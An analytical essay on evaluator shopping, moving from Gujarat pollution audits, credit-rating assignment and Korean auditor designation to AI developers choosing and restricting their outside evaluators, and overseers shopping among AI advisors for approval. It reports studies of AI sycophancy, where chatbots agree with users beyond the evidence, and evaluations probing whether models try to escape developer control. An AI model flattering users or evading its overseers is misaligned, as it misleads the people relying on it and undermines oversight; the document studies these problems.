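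J-PAL's announcement, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, also promised that someone would double-check the auditors' work. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that four years later, officials were still only reading the reports at their desks, and nobody was repeating measurements in the plants. 3ie helped pay for the experiment, so it had no reason to play down the reform's success. No official told 3ie why the checks weren't happening, but 3ie suggests that a shortage of staff or money, or resistance from the auditors, may be to blame.

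The state therefore adopted a different system from the one that had cut false reports by 80%, and neither organization gives measurements of how well it works. Random assignment should still stop plants from shopping for an auditor. But an assigned auditor who expects no back-check can invent a number just under the limit, and an official reading the report can't tell that it was invented. Officials could at least look for auditors whose readings cluster just under the limit, which would cost almost nothing.

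Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on versions of the scheme but kept letting factories certify their own compliance. Unlike Gujarat, they had no court order and no existing corps of auditors.

India's national government introduced environmental auditors in 2025, partly because nearly half of the technical posts at the state pollution boards were vacant. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* says that auditors will be assigned to projects at random. But companies may also hire auditors themselves, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), and the rules leave payment to later guidelines. If companies can use the audits they bought to show compliance, they could still shop for a favorable auditor despite the random assignments.

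### The American plan to assign rating agencies

In May 2010, the US Senate voted for an amendment to take the choice of rating agency away from issuers of structured finance. Senator Al Franken proposed it and later credited a Republican colleague, Roger Wicker, as its co-author. It would have set up a Credit Rating Agency Board to decide which agencies qualified and choose one to give each new product its first rating. The day after the vote, *No Franken-scare for Moody's* (Barr, 2010) reported that investors doubted the amendment would do the agencies further financial damage.

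The final Dodd-Frank Act replaced the Senate's proposed board for assigning raters with a study by the SEC. Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* explains that the SEC then had to adopt the Senate's plan unless it found a better alternative. But the text of the law, published by GPO, the government's printing office, also says that the SEC should set up an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", which gave the SEC room not to set one up at all.

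The SEC's staff delivered the report in December 2012, five months late. They had read 32 comment letters, only six of them from rating agencies, according to JD Supra. The staff considered three options, according to the law firm Orrick: an assignment system, changes to Rule 17g-5 (which gives unhired agencies access to deal data), and other ways of paying agencies that would reward accuracy. They chose none of them and suggested a public discussion, which the SEC held in May 2013.

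Some investors and rating agencies liked assignment, but most of the securitization industry opposed it, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012). The Structured Finance Industry Group, which represented issuers, investors and rating agencies, set out the objections most fully in a 2013 letter, but conceded that some of its members disagreed.

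The group argued that assignment would not remove the conflict of interest. The Senate's plan let issuers buy additional ratings, and most would have kept hiring their usual agencies because investors wanted those names. This is true, but investors could still have compared the assigned rating with the others. If the hired agencies had rated 80% of a deal AAA and the assigned one only 70%, investors would have seen the disagreement. Griffin and colleagues could find such disagreements from before the crisis only in private records.

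The group also worried about quality. An issuer picks an agency that knows its kind of loans, while an assigned agency might have to learn about them first, and the delay could make the issuer miss a favorable market. This concern is reasonable for unusual assets, but every large agency already has experience with common ones such as home loans.

Assignment would also have cost more. Issuers would have paid for at least one more rating, which small issuers would have felt most. Lenders set interest rates long before anyone pools their loans, so they would have had to allow for the chance that the strictest agency might rate the pool. The group expected them to pass the cost on to borrowers or lend less. But honest ratings would have imposed some of that cost anyway, since the cheap credit of 2006 depended partly on undeserved AAA ratings.

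The objection about government influence is harder to answer. Congress wanted investors to rely less on ratings, and a federal board that picked the rater would seem to vouch for the result. The law also forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, and a board that graded agencies might do so indirectly. In FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Special Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings*, a lawyer named Lofchie imagined politicians asking why certain issuers had been downgraded. The Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), a Washington think tank, replied that the government already decides which agencies' ratings count. But choosing an agency for every deal is a much greater power than registering nine or ten agencies. A lottery among all registered agencies would take most of that power away from the board, but it would also send some deals to weak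 agencies.

In July 2013, Franken (2013) complained in the Senate that the SEC still had not proposed meaningful reforms. The SEC has taken no further action on the question since that year, according to Brookings' *Credit rating agency reform is incomplete*. An SEC advisory committee looked at assignment again in 2019 and 2020 but decided not to recommend it, preferring more disclosure and a bondholder vote on the choice of agency (Structured Finance Association, *Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations (NRSROs) Play Vital Role in Capital Markets*, 2021). Even critics of the agencies seem to have stopped pressing for assignment. The International Institute of Law and Finance's *Petition for Policy Clarification on Credit Rating Agencies* (2023) asked the SEC to finish the Dodd-Frank reforms, but none of its three requests concerned assignment.

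The plan failed without being tried out. The people who would have had to change their business objected in detail, the investors the plan was meant to protect were divided, and the law let the SEC postpone a decision indefinitely. A pilot on one type of loan could have tested most of the objections.

### Six years of free choice, three of designation

Korea has adopted assignment for financial audits. After an accounting scandal at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering, its legislature rewrote the audit law in 2017. Since 2020, a listed company that has chosen its own auditor for six years must spend the next three with a firm that the financial regulator designates. Samsung Electronics, which had kept the same audit firm for about four decades, had to switch in the first round.

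The company can no longer pick a lenient successor, as it could under Korea's earlier six-year limit. Auditors may therefore do better work even in the years of free choice, because they expect the next firm to review it.

The older evidence is encouraging. Long before 2020, Korean regulators designated auditors for companies that had broken accounting rules or showed other warning signs. Kim and Yi (2009), in *Does Auditor Designation by the Regulatory Authority Improve Audit Quality?*, found that these companies made smaller discretionary adjustments to their profits than companies that had changed auditors voluntarily. But designation may not explain the whole difference, because managers who know that a regulator is watching may be more careful whoever audits them. The result also may not apply to the current system, which covers sound companies as well as those with known problems.

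The effect of the 2020 system is hard to isolate because Korea introduced standard audit hours and stricter audits of internal controls at around the same time, and the first designated audits coincided with the pandemic. Any of these could have raised fees or made accounts more cautious in those years.

Companies have complained mainly about the fees. The regulator picks the firm, but the company has to negotiate the price with it and can't switch to another. Companies also objected to paying a new firm to learn their business, and some faced disputes when the designated auditor wanted to correct accounts that its predecessor had approved. Such disputes are expensive, but they may also be a sign that the system works, because a new auditor chosen by the company might have let the old figures stand.

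Business groups asked for a longer period of free choice. In 2023 the regulator kept the six-and-three-year cycle, partly because it had too little data to judge the results, and cut the number of other grounds for designation. In 2024 it announced that companies with especially good audit oversight could put off designation for three years. This rewards companies for strengthening their audit committees. But the regulator now has to judge which committees are really independent, and a company that wants to keep a friendly auditor has a reason to look well governed.

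### Choosing an assignment system

The body that assigns evaluators should want accurate opinions. A regulator usually does, but it may also want cheap home loans or a calm market, and an industry association may want satisfied members. Random assignment by software, as in Gujarat, limits the influence of these other goals because officials can't steer a case toward a particular firm. They still control which firms are in the pool, so they should publish the entry rules and the results of each draw.

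A lottery gives a careless firm as much work as a careful one. Assigning more work to accurate firms would reward quality, but it requires a reliable measure of accuracy. Pollution can be measured again within days, while a bond rating may take years to prove wrong. Suppose a grade is meant for bonds with a 2% chance of defaulting within three years, but a lax agency gives it to bonds with a 4% chance. If the lax agency and an honest one each rate 100 bonds, the honest one has a 14% chance of four or more defaults, and the lax one has a 23% chance of two or fewer. A board that relied on three years of results would often reward the wrong agency. A more practical compromise is a lottery among firms that meet a minimum standard, with larger shares for accurate firms only where accuracy can be checked quickly.

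How long an assignment should last depends on how much the evaluator has to learn. A year was enough for a pollution auditor in Gujarat, but Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms for financial auditors. If the client may hire the assigned firm afterward, the firm has a reason to please the client toward the end of the term. Banning such hiring for a few years would remove most of that incentive.

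The client can still provide the money, as factories in Gujarat now do, provided it can't withhold or negotiate the fee. Someone else should set the fee, since an assigned auditor could otherwise overcharge a client that can't go elsewhere. The fee also has to vary with the difficulty of the work, because a flat fee would overpay for simple cases and tempt auditors to cut corners on complicated ones.

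Officials who set budgets will be tempted to drop back-checks, as Gujarat did, because repeating measurements costs money every year, while assigning evaluators is visible and cheap once the software exists. Setting aside part of each fee for back-checks from the start would make them harder to cut. When measurements can't be repeated, a second evaluator can analyze the same files without seeing the first opinion. This reveals carelessness and favoritism, but not a flaw in a model that both evaluators use.

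## AI developers that choose their own outside evaluators

The companies that build the most advanced AI models choose their own outside evaluators and negotiate terms with them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, those evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo, which tests whether models work against their developers, argues that this is too late because a model can do harm while the company is training it or using it internally.

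In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, promised the same. Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. Six METR staff now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares these evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station in the largest banks. But a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

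The program OpenAI announced in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is narrower. It covers Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models), each with an agreed task. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to escape their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Safety researchers told NPR that the program fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

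The terms differ considerably, even within one company:

| Evaluator and developer | Who pays | What the evaluator can see | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Access comparable to an employee's, with details still unsettled | No agreed standard yet |
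| METR at OpenAI | METR's donors | Records and saved versions of the model from one large training run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, though OpenAI covers the computing costs | A handful of models, their written reasoning and selected tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't report results on internal-only models |

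Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the pilot. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but a developer could also use this power to keep out a difficult evaluator, much as Enron's managers got Carl Bass taken off their audit. Transluce can ask for more access during the six-week pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so any refusal will at least be public. Transluce can also take a dispute to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

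### What a developer can remove from a report

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which rule out redacting a finding simply because it is unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. If an employee's account is the only evidence that a safety decision was hurried, readers might learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement.

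The ban on publishing Transluce's results for internal-only models is more restrictive. Evaluators wanted to work inside the companies largely to examine models before release. The board's safety committee will get the full report, but the public won't see those results.

The largest redactions so far came in a report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

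A committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report. White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

These redactions are less misleading than a hidden shadow rating, because METR could publish its main conclusions and say that evidence was missing. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently, and outsiders cannot check.

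METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An evaluator catering to Anthropic would be unlikely to have published that. This is only one case, though, and the disagreement did not require Anthropic to stop anything.

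A developer may also be able to withdraw from an assessment before the report is finished. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, any of which could have withdrawn partway through. All four appear in the report. If the evaluator were not free to announce a withdrawal, a developer could drop an assessment that was going badly, as issuers once dropped shadow ratings.

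### Fees, free access and other ties

METR gets its money from donations and a small contract with the European Union's AI office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading developers, but it does use a large amount of free access to their models. Elizabeth Barnes of METR has said the drawback of this policy is that METR has to compete with the companies it evaluates for people who understand the latest safety research.

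Anthropic has a more conventional arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm, which it will pay directly for evaluation. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither was available yet. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

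Accenture is in a similar position to an audit firm that also sells consulting to its client. The evaluation fee may be small compared with Accenture's total income, but the managers who run the work with Anthropic have more at stake, like the partners in a local audit office. After a harsh report, they could lose the wider relationship as well as the fee.

OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. An evaluator also has more than its fees at stake if its client might buy it. Mowshowitz cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down.

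Refusing payment from developers removes the most obvious pressure on an evaluator, but developers still control access to their models. A nonprofit that can study unreleased models attracts donors and good researchers, and it could lose both if developers stopped giving it access. An evaluator might soften a report to keep that access.

Evaluators' personal ties to AI developers matter too. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit. But few people can evaluate AI systems, and many of them know one another, so a strict rule against such ties might leave only evaluators who know too little to find a problem.

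### Publishing the best of many test results

A developer can also shop by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, ranks models by asking visitors to vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that a few large developers had privately tested many versions there before choosing one to release. Meta tested 27 before it launched Llama 4.

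In the researchers' simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the leaderboard's scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of its comparisons.

Part of such a gain can be real. If the ten versions differ in quality, the one with the highest score will usually be better than average. Suppose the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 60 points, and chance in the voting adds errors with a standard deviation of 25. The best of ten will then score about 100 points above the average version, of which roughly 85 are real and 15 are luck. New votes after the release would correct the 15 points, but not the score of a version that was good mainly at pleasing the site's visitors, since the new voters would probably like the same things.

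In April 2025, Meta advertised a high leaderboard score from an experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the model it released. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their rules.

Ion Stoica, one of the leaderboard's founders, said the study contained inaccuracies and questionable analysis. The operators pointed out that they had described private testing publicly since March 2024 and that any developer could submit more models. They also saw no sense in publishing scores for models people couldn't use. But withholding those scores is like hiding a rating because the bond was never sold. Readers need to know at least how many versions a developer tested to judge how much luck and tailoring may have raised the published score. Letting every developer test more models would be fairer to developers, but it would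 not make the winning scores more accurate.

### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

As with bond ratings and company audits, the central weakness of AI model evaluation is that the client picks the evaluator and helps set the terms. Some findings from finance apply less well to AI.

Rating agencies publish their criteria, so researchers could compare S&P's ratings with the results of its own model. AI evaluators have no agreed standard for how safe an AI model should be or how to test it. If two evaluators disagree, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether one catered to the developer, used a weaker test or honestly judged the evidence differently.

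There are also few capable evaluators, and several of them work with more than one developer. A developer that dropped METR would struggle to find an equally respected replacement, so its threat to leave is weaker than a bond issuer's was. The developer can still decide which evaluator examines which risk. Evaluators also have only a handful of possible clients, so one that loses access to a leading developer can no longer study a large part of its field. A large audit firm has thousands of clients and depends less on any one of them.

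For now, a favorable evaluation is also worth less to a developer than an AAA rating was to an issuer. No regulator lets a developer hold less capital because an evaluator approved its model. This may be partly why evaluators can publish long, qualified reports instead of a single grade. A favorable evaluation would be worth more if the law attached a benefit to it, as several current proposals would.

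### Licensed verifiers that compete for developers

Under these proposals, the state would decide what safety outcomes it wants and license private organizations to certify that developers meet them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls the idea "regulatory markets". In AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which opposes the usual version, the essay traces how far it has spread:

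- Connecticut's AI law, passed in spring 2026, creates a pilot with up to five licensed verifiers. Their certificates will help companies in court, though without protecting them completely from liability.
- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, which would also report to federal overseers.
- California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a shield from some lawsuits, but it failed this session.
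- Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

Supporters of private verifiers have a good argument that ordinary regulation would do worse. Legislators and agencies understand AI systems less well than the companies that build them, and a rule written today may be out of date before it takes effect. A private verifier can hire specialists and change its tests whenever the models change. If several verifiers compete, each has a reason to find cheaper and better tests, and the state can take away the license of any that certifies unsafe models. India's understaffed pollution boards show what can happen when the government has to do all the checking itself.

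The developer would usually choose and pay the verifier, so verifiers could compete by being lenient, as rating agencies did. The state would have to catch the lenient verifiers.

Suppose a verifier would lose a $5 million fee by refusing a certificate, and would have a 1% chance of losing its license over a later failure if it issued the certificate carelessly. Refusing is more profitable only if the license is worth more than $500 million in future profits. Few verifiers would have that much to lose. The state could raise that 1% chance by repeating some of the tests itself, but it would then need some of the expertise it was hoping to do without.

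### Whether insurers would be stricter

AI Frontiers proposes instead that developers be required to buy liability insurance for harm their models might cause. Insurers would assess the risk before setting a price. An insurer that was too lenient would have to pay the claims, whereas a lenient rating agency lost only some of its reputation. If the insurer also hired the evaluator, the evaluator would be working for someone who wanted to hear about problems.

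Developers could still shop for an insurer. Suppose a developer's expected claims are $100 million a year, and three insurers honestly estimate them with a standard deviation of $20 million. The lowest of the three estimates will average about $83 million. If insurers charge what they expect to pay, the developer will choose the most optimistic one and pay too little.

An insurer that keeps losing money this way will raise its prices, and experienced insurers add a margin because they know they tend to win the business they have underpriced. This correction works well for car accidents because they happen every day. But a catastrophe caused by AI might not happen for many years, and an insurer could collect premiums and pay bonuses until then.

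A limit on the payout weakens the incentive further. Suppose a developer's policy covers up to $1 billion. Each year there is a 1% chance of an accident costing $1 billion and a 0.1% chance of a disaster costing $200 billion:

| | Expected cost per year | Saved by halving the chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| To everyone harmed | $210 million | $100 million |
| To the insurer | $11 million | $0.5 million |

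The insurer would press the developer hard to prevent ordinary accidents, but it would gain almost nothing from preventing the disaster. Raising the limit to $200 billion would fix the incentive only if the insurer could pay that much. Otherwise the disaster would bankrupt the insurer and leave most of the victims unpaid, and the insurer would lose only the capital it held.

Insurers may also have reasons to look safer than they are. Some US life insurers use generous private ratings to reduce the capital they hold, and an AI insurer could try the same. A developer could set up its own insurance company, or look for one that passes most of the risk to others and so has less reason to investigate the developer. A regulator would have to set the minimum cover, ban insurers that the developer controls and check that the rest can pay claims. Requiring developers to disclose which insurers had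 refused them and why would also help.

With those rules, insurance would probably protect better against moderate, fairly frequent harms than a verifier paid by the developer. It would protect poorly against rare disasters whose losses exceed any insurer's capital, and these disasters are the main reason for embedding evaluators.

### Standard terms and an auditor of the auditors

AI developers currently sign a separate contract with each evaluator, and outsiders rarely see the terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people would have to wait before moving between a developer and its auditor, in either direction. The auditor would choose its own measures instead of checking only those the developer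 had selected.

The paper also calls for an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the American audit regulator, the PCAOB. This body could set standards, subject to government approval, and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Separately, donors, investors, insurers and the developers would fund public assessments of the quality of the audits.

Brundage and colleagues are less definite about payment. They call for urgent work on how auditors could depend less on the companies they audit, but their main recommendations don't settle on another way to pay them. Several of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, and others work for a company that insures AI risks. These contributors know the practical problems well, but their employers would also gain from a larger market for audits.

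Standard terms would stop a developer from offering access only to an evaluator that accepts more redactions. They wouldn't stop it from choosing the most lenient evaluator among those that sign, or from misleading a strict one. The paper defines four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the lowest, where auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, which isn't yet feasible.

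If AI developers paid into a shared fund whose independent board chose the evaluators, no developer could cut an evaluator's income by dropping it. For example, five developers could each contribute $20 million a year. A developer could still shut an evaluator out of its offices and systems, so the board would also need a legal right of access that lasts for the whole assessment.

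## Overseers who choose among AI advisors

An overseer is a person or body responsible for approving, correcting or stopping an AI system. An AI advisor is any AI model whose judgment someone consults before deciding. An overseer can get another opinion from an AI advisor in seconds, whereas a developer that wants another outside evaluation has to find a willing evaluator and negotiate terms.

Suppose an AI agent proposes to rewrite a company's payment software over a weekend, and a manager has to approve the plan. The manager asks a model whether the plan is safe, and the answer is no. The manager can then try to get a yes by asking a different model or rewording the question, perhaps adding that the team has already tested most of the changes. Even asking the same model again may work, because models generate text partly at random and don't always reach the same conclusion.

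Another answer from an AI advisor usually costs pennies, while another rating for a CDO cost roughly $500,000. Asking again also leaves no public trace because nobody has to report it, whereas a US company has to report dismissing its auditor.

The manager may be acting in good faith, since the first model might have misinterpreted the plan and a clearer question would then get a better answer. But a manager who asks again after every objection and never after an approval will get too many approvals.

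### What an approval is worth after several attempts

If each advisor wrongly approves a bad plan with probability p, and the advisors make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one of n advisors approves it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each advisor independently has a 10% chance of approving a bad plan, a manager who asks five advisors has a 41% chance of getting at least one approval, and a manager who asks twenty has an 88% chance.

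Real models don't err independently, partly because developers train them in similar ways. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten LLM judges (large language models that grade or classify other material). The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a much higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of three models on 568 questions. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

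Correlations of this size would change the chance of getting at least one approval for a bad plan as follows:

| Advisors asked | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.21 | Correlation of 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 17% | 12% |
| 5 | 41% | 30% | 15% |
| 10 | 65% | 42% | 16% |
| 20 | 88% | 53% | 18% |

The last two columns assume that some bad plans look more convincing than others to all the advisors (a beta-binomial model). They are only illustrations, since neither study measured how models judge plans, but they suggest that 41% and 88% are too high for someone who asks several good models the same question. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found stronger correlations among the most accurate judges, even when they came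 from different companies. These shared errors also limit what a panel of models can catch.

Models that share many errors can still disagree. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models on legal questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The best single model was right on 90.5% of the questions, but at least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 8% of the questions the best model was wrong and another was right. Asking another model can therefore correct a mistake, if the person asking can recognize the better answer.

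An approval is also weaker evidence for a board that sees nothing else if the manager asked more advisors to get it. Suppose half of all plans are bad, and independent advisors judge good and bad plans correctly 90% of the time. If the manager asks one advisor and it approves, the plan has a 90% chance of being good. If the manager asks five and shows the board an approval from any of them, the chance falls to 71%. With twenty advisors it is 53%, barely above the 50% chance without any advice.

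The manager saw all five answers and so has far better information than the board. If four advisors objected and one approved, the plan has only about a 1 in 730 chance of being good. The manager can be misled only by disregarding the objections, for instance by deciding that the first four models hadn't understood the question.

### How far a change of model or wording can change the answer

Researchers often use language models to label texts, such as by marking which sentences in a party manifesto take a right-wing position on the economy. They then test whether the label is more common in one group of texts than in another, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) examined how easily a researcher could get a desired result from such a test by choosing the model and the prompt.

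One study repeated 37 labeling tasks from published research with 18 models, using five to seven prompts for each task. It used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses and compared the results with those from human labels. Where the human labels showed no significant difference between two groups, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one in 94.4% of cases. Where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%.

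Limiting the choice to the seven best models helped only partly, because a researcher could still produce a false difference in 69.7% of cases. With a single prompt, each of these models produced one about 27% of the time on average, so the freedom to choose raised the chance to about 70%. The models' errors must have overlapped substantially, because 35 or more independent attempts at 27% each would almost certainly have produced at least one false difference. Baumann and colleagues warn that it is virtually impossible to tell afterward whether a researcher chose the combination for its result.

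These percentages would probably be lower for a manager who asks whether a plan is safe. A significance test can turn small differences in labeling into opposite conclusions, especially when a result is close to the threshold, and a manager who asks a plain question can't take advantage of that. The models were also older, with GPT-4o among the best. However, Baumann and colleagues used a setting that makes a model's answers as repeatable as possible, so their figures exclude anything a person could gain by repeating a question.

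*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compares ten newer models. In one test, 60 judges, which differed in model, prompt detail and amount of reasoning, graded answers to 600 difficult exam questions. Each judge saw the question, the correct answer and another AI model's answer, and decided whether that answer was right. The judges' average accuracy was 96.5%.

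A judge's leniency here is the share of its errors in which it accepted a wrong answer rather than rejecting a right one. Leniency was 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, a difference of 56.1 percentage points. Because both models made few errors, the gap is much smaller as a share of all verdicts. Going by the error counts, Gemini wrongly accepted an answer in about 5.8% of its verdicts, and Terra in about 1.8%. Switching from Terra to Gemini would therefore roughly triple the number of wrong answers accepted. Gemini may have been unusually lenient here because another Google model had written the answers.

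Average leniency also depended on the prompt's wording, falling from 81.3% with a minimal prompt to 52.4% with a long one that included detailed instructions and examples. The amount of reasoning made no clear difference.

Even so, a person shopping for a verdict would often have failed, because all 60 judges agreed on 429 of the 600 answers, regardless of model or prompt. On the 47 most ambiguous answers, changing only the model changed the verdict 36.5% of the time. Bond issuers also had more opportunity to shop when an asset was hard to rate. The ambiguous cases are probably the better guide to what an overseer would find, because the judges in this test were given the correct answers, while nobody can give a manager the correct answer about an agent's plan.

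### Whether people choose the advisor that agrees

AI models often agree with their users more than the evidence supports, a tendency known as sycophancy. Many researchers expect sycophancy to push people further toward what they already think. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with 1,510 American adults recruited online in March 2026.

Each participant faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money, how much to give to a stranger or what a taxpayer would owe. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly gave them no chatbot, an ordinary chatbot, or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. Conversations lasted up to four minutes, and participants then made their final choice.

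The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised favored the user's leaning. It still brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Without a chatbot, the two groups' average choices were about one standard deviation apart, and a conversation narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. On questions with a correct answer, the conversation also moved people closer to that answer. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann had asked to predict the effect, 82.3% expected the gap to widen.

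With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the arguments favored the user's leaning, and the gap was about the same as with no chatbot, so the extra sycophancy only cancelled the benefit of the advice. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it, while still learning from the facts and objections they are given. Consistent with this, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap more among people who used AI at least weekly.

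After each conversation, participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later decision, knowing that the researchers would act on this choice for some of them. Overall, 65% wanted the same one again. The share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic version than for the ordinary one, a difference that could be due to chance, and participants also found the sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. The share was 5.6 points higher for GPT-5.2 than for the older GPT-4o, so participants seem to have cared more about model quality than about additional flattery.

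Other experiments have found that people do prefer agreement. In one of five experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to discuss a personal situation with three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. Afterward, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

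In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had about 400 people either discuss policy questions with a chatbot or get its feedback on emails they had written. People found a chatbot instructed to put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than an ordinary one. They rated two versions instructed to be more agreeable no higher than the ordinary one. Yet in separate tests where simulated users disputed the chatbots' answers to factual questions, the ordinary chatbot was only 59.6% accurate, compared with 81.9% for the accuracy-first version. The choice of chatbot had no clear effect on the quality of the finished emails or on how often people changed their opinions, but with only about 50 people for each version in each task, the study could easily have missed modest effects.

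The three studies are consistent if people like the amount of agreement that ordinary chatbots give them but don't want much more. Ibrahim and colleagues removed affirming language from their neutral chatbot's replies, so their participants chose between agreement and almost none, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's chose between an ordinary amount and a larger one.

People who seem to want an AI to agree with them may partly want accuracy. If they believe they are right, they will naturally think that an AI that gives the same answer is right too. Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered an experiment in May that could separate the two motives. They planned to have 800 people answer questions and rate AI answers to the same questions, with half learning the correct answer before rating. If people who know they were wrong still rate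 an AI that made the same mistake higher than one that made a different mistake, they would be rewarding agreement for its own sake.

These experiments provide good evidence about everyday advice but little evidence about how persistently an overseer would shop for an opinion. The participants didn't need approval to go ahead with anything. A manager with a deadline gains from an approval immediately, while the harm from a bad plan may come later or fall on other people, much as life insurers can gain from inflated ratings on their own bonds. The participants also chose a chatbot for a future conversation or rated its manner, whereas a manager shopping for an opinion would choose among several answers to the same question.

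### When welcome answers get less checking

An overseer who never switches advisors can still favor welcome answers by checking unwelcome ones more carefully. Suppose an advisor judges 50 good plans and 50 bad ones and is wrong about 10% of each, so it rejects five good plans and approves five bad ones. An overseer who investigates every rejection but accepts every approval will rescue the five good plans and let the five bad ones go ahead. All the remaining mistakes are then wrongful approvals, even though the advisor was unbiased.

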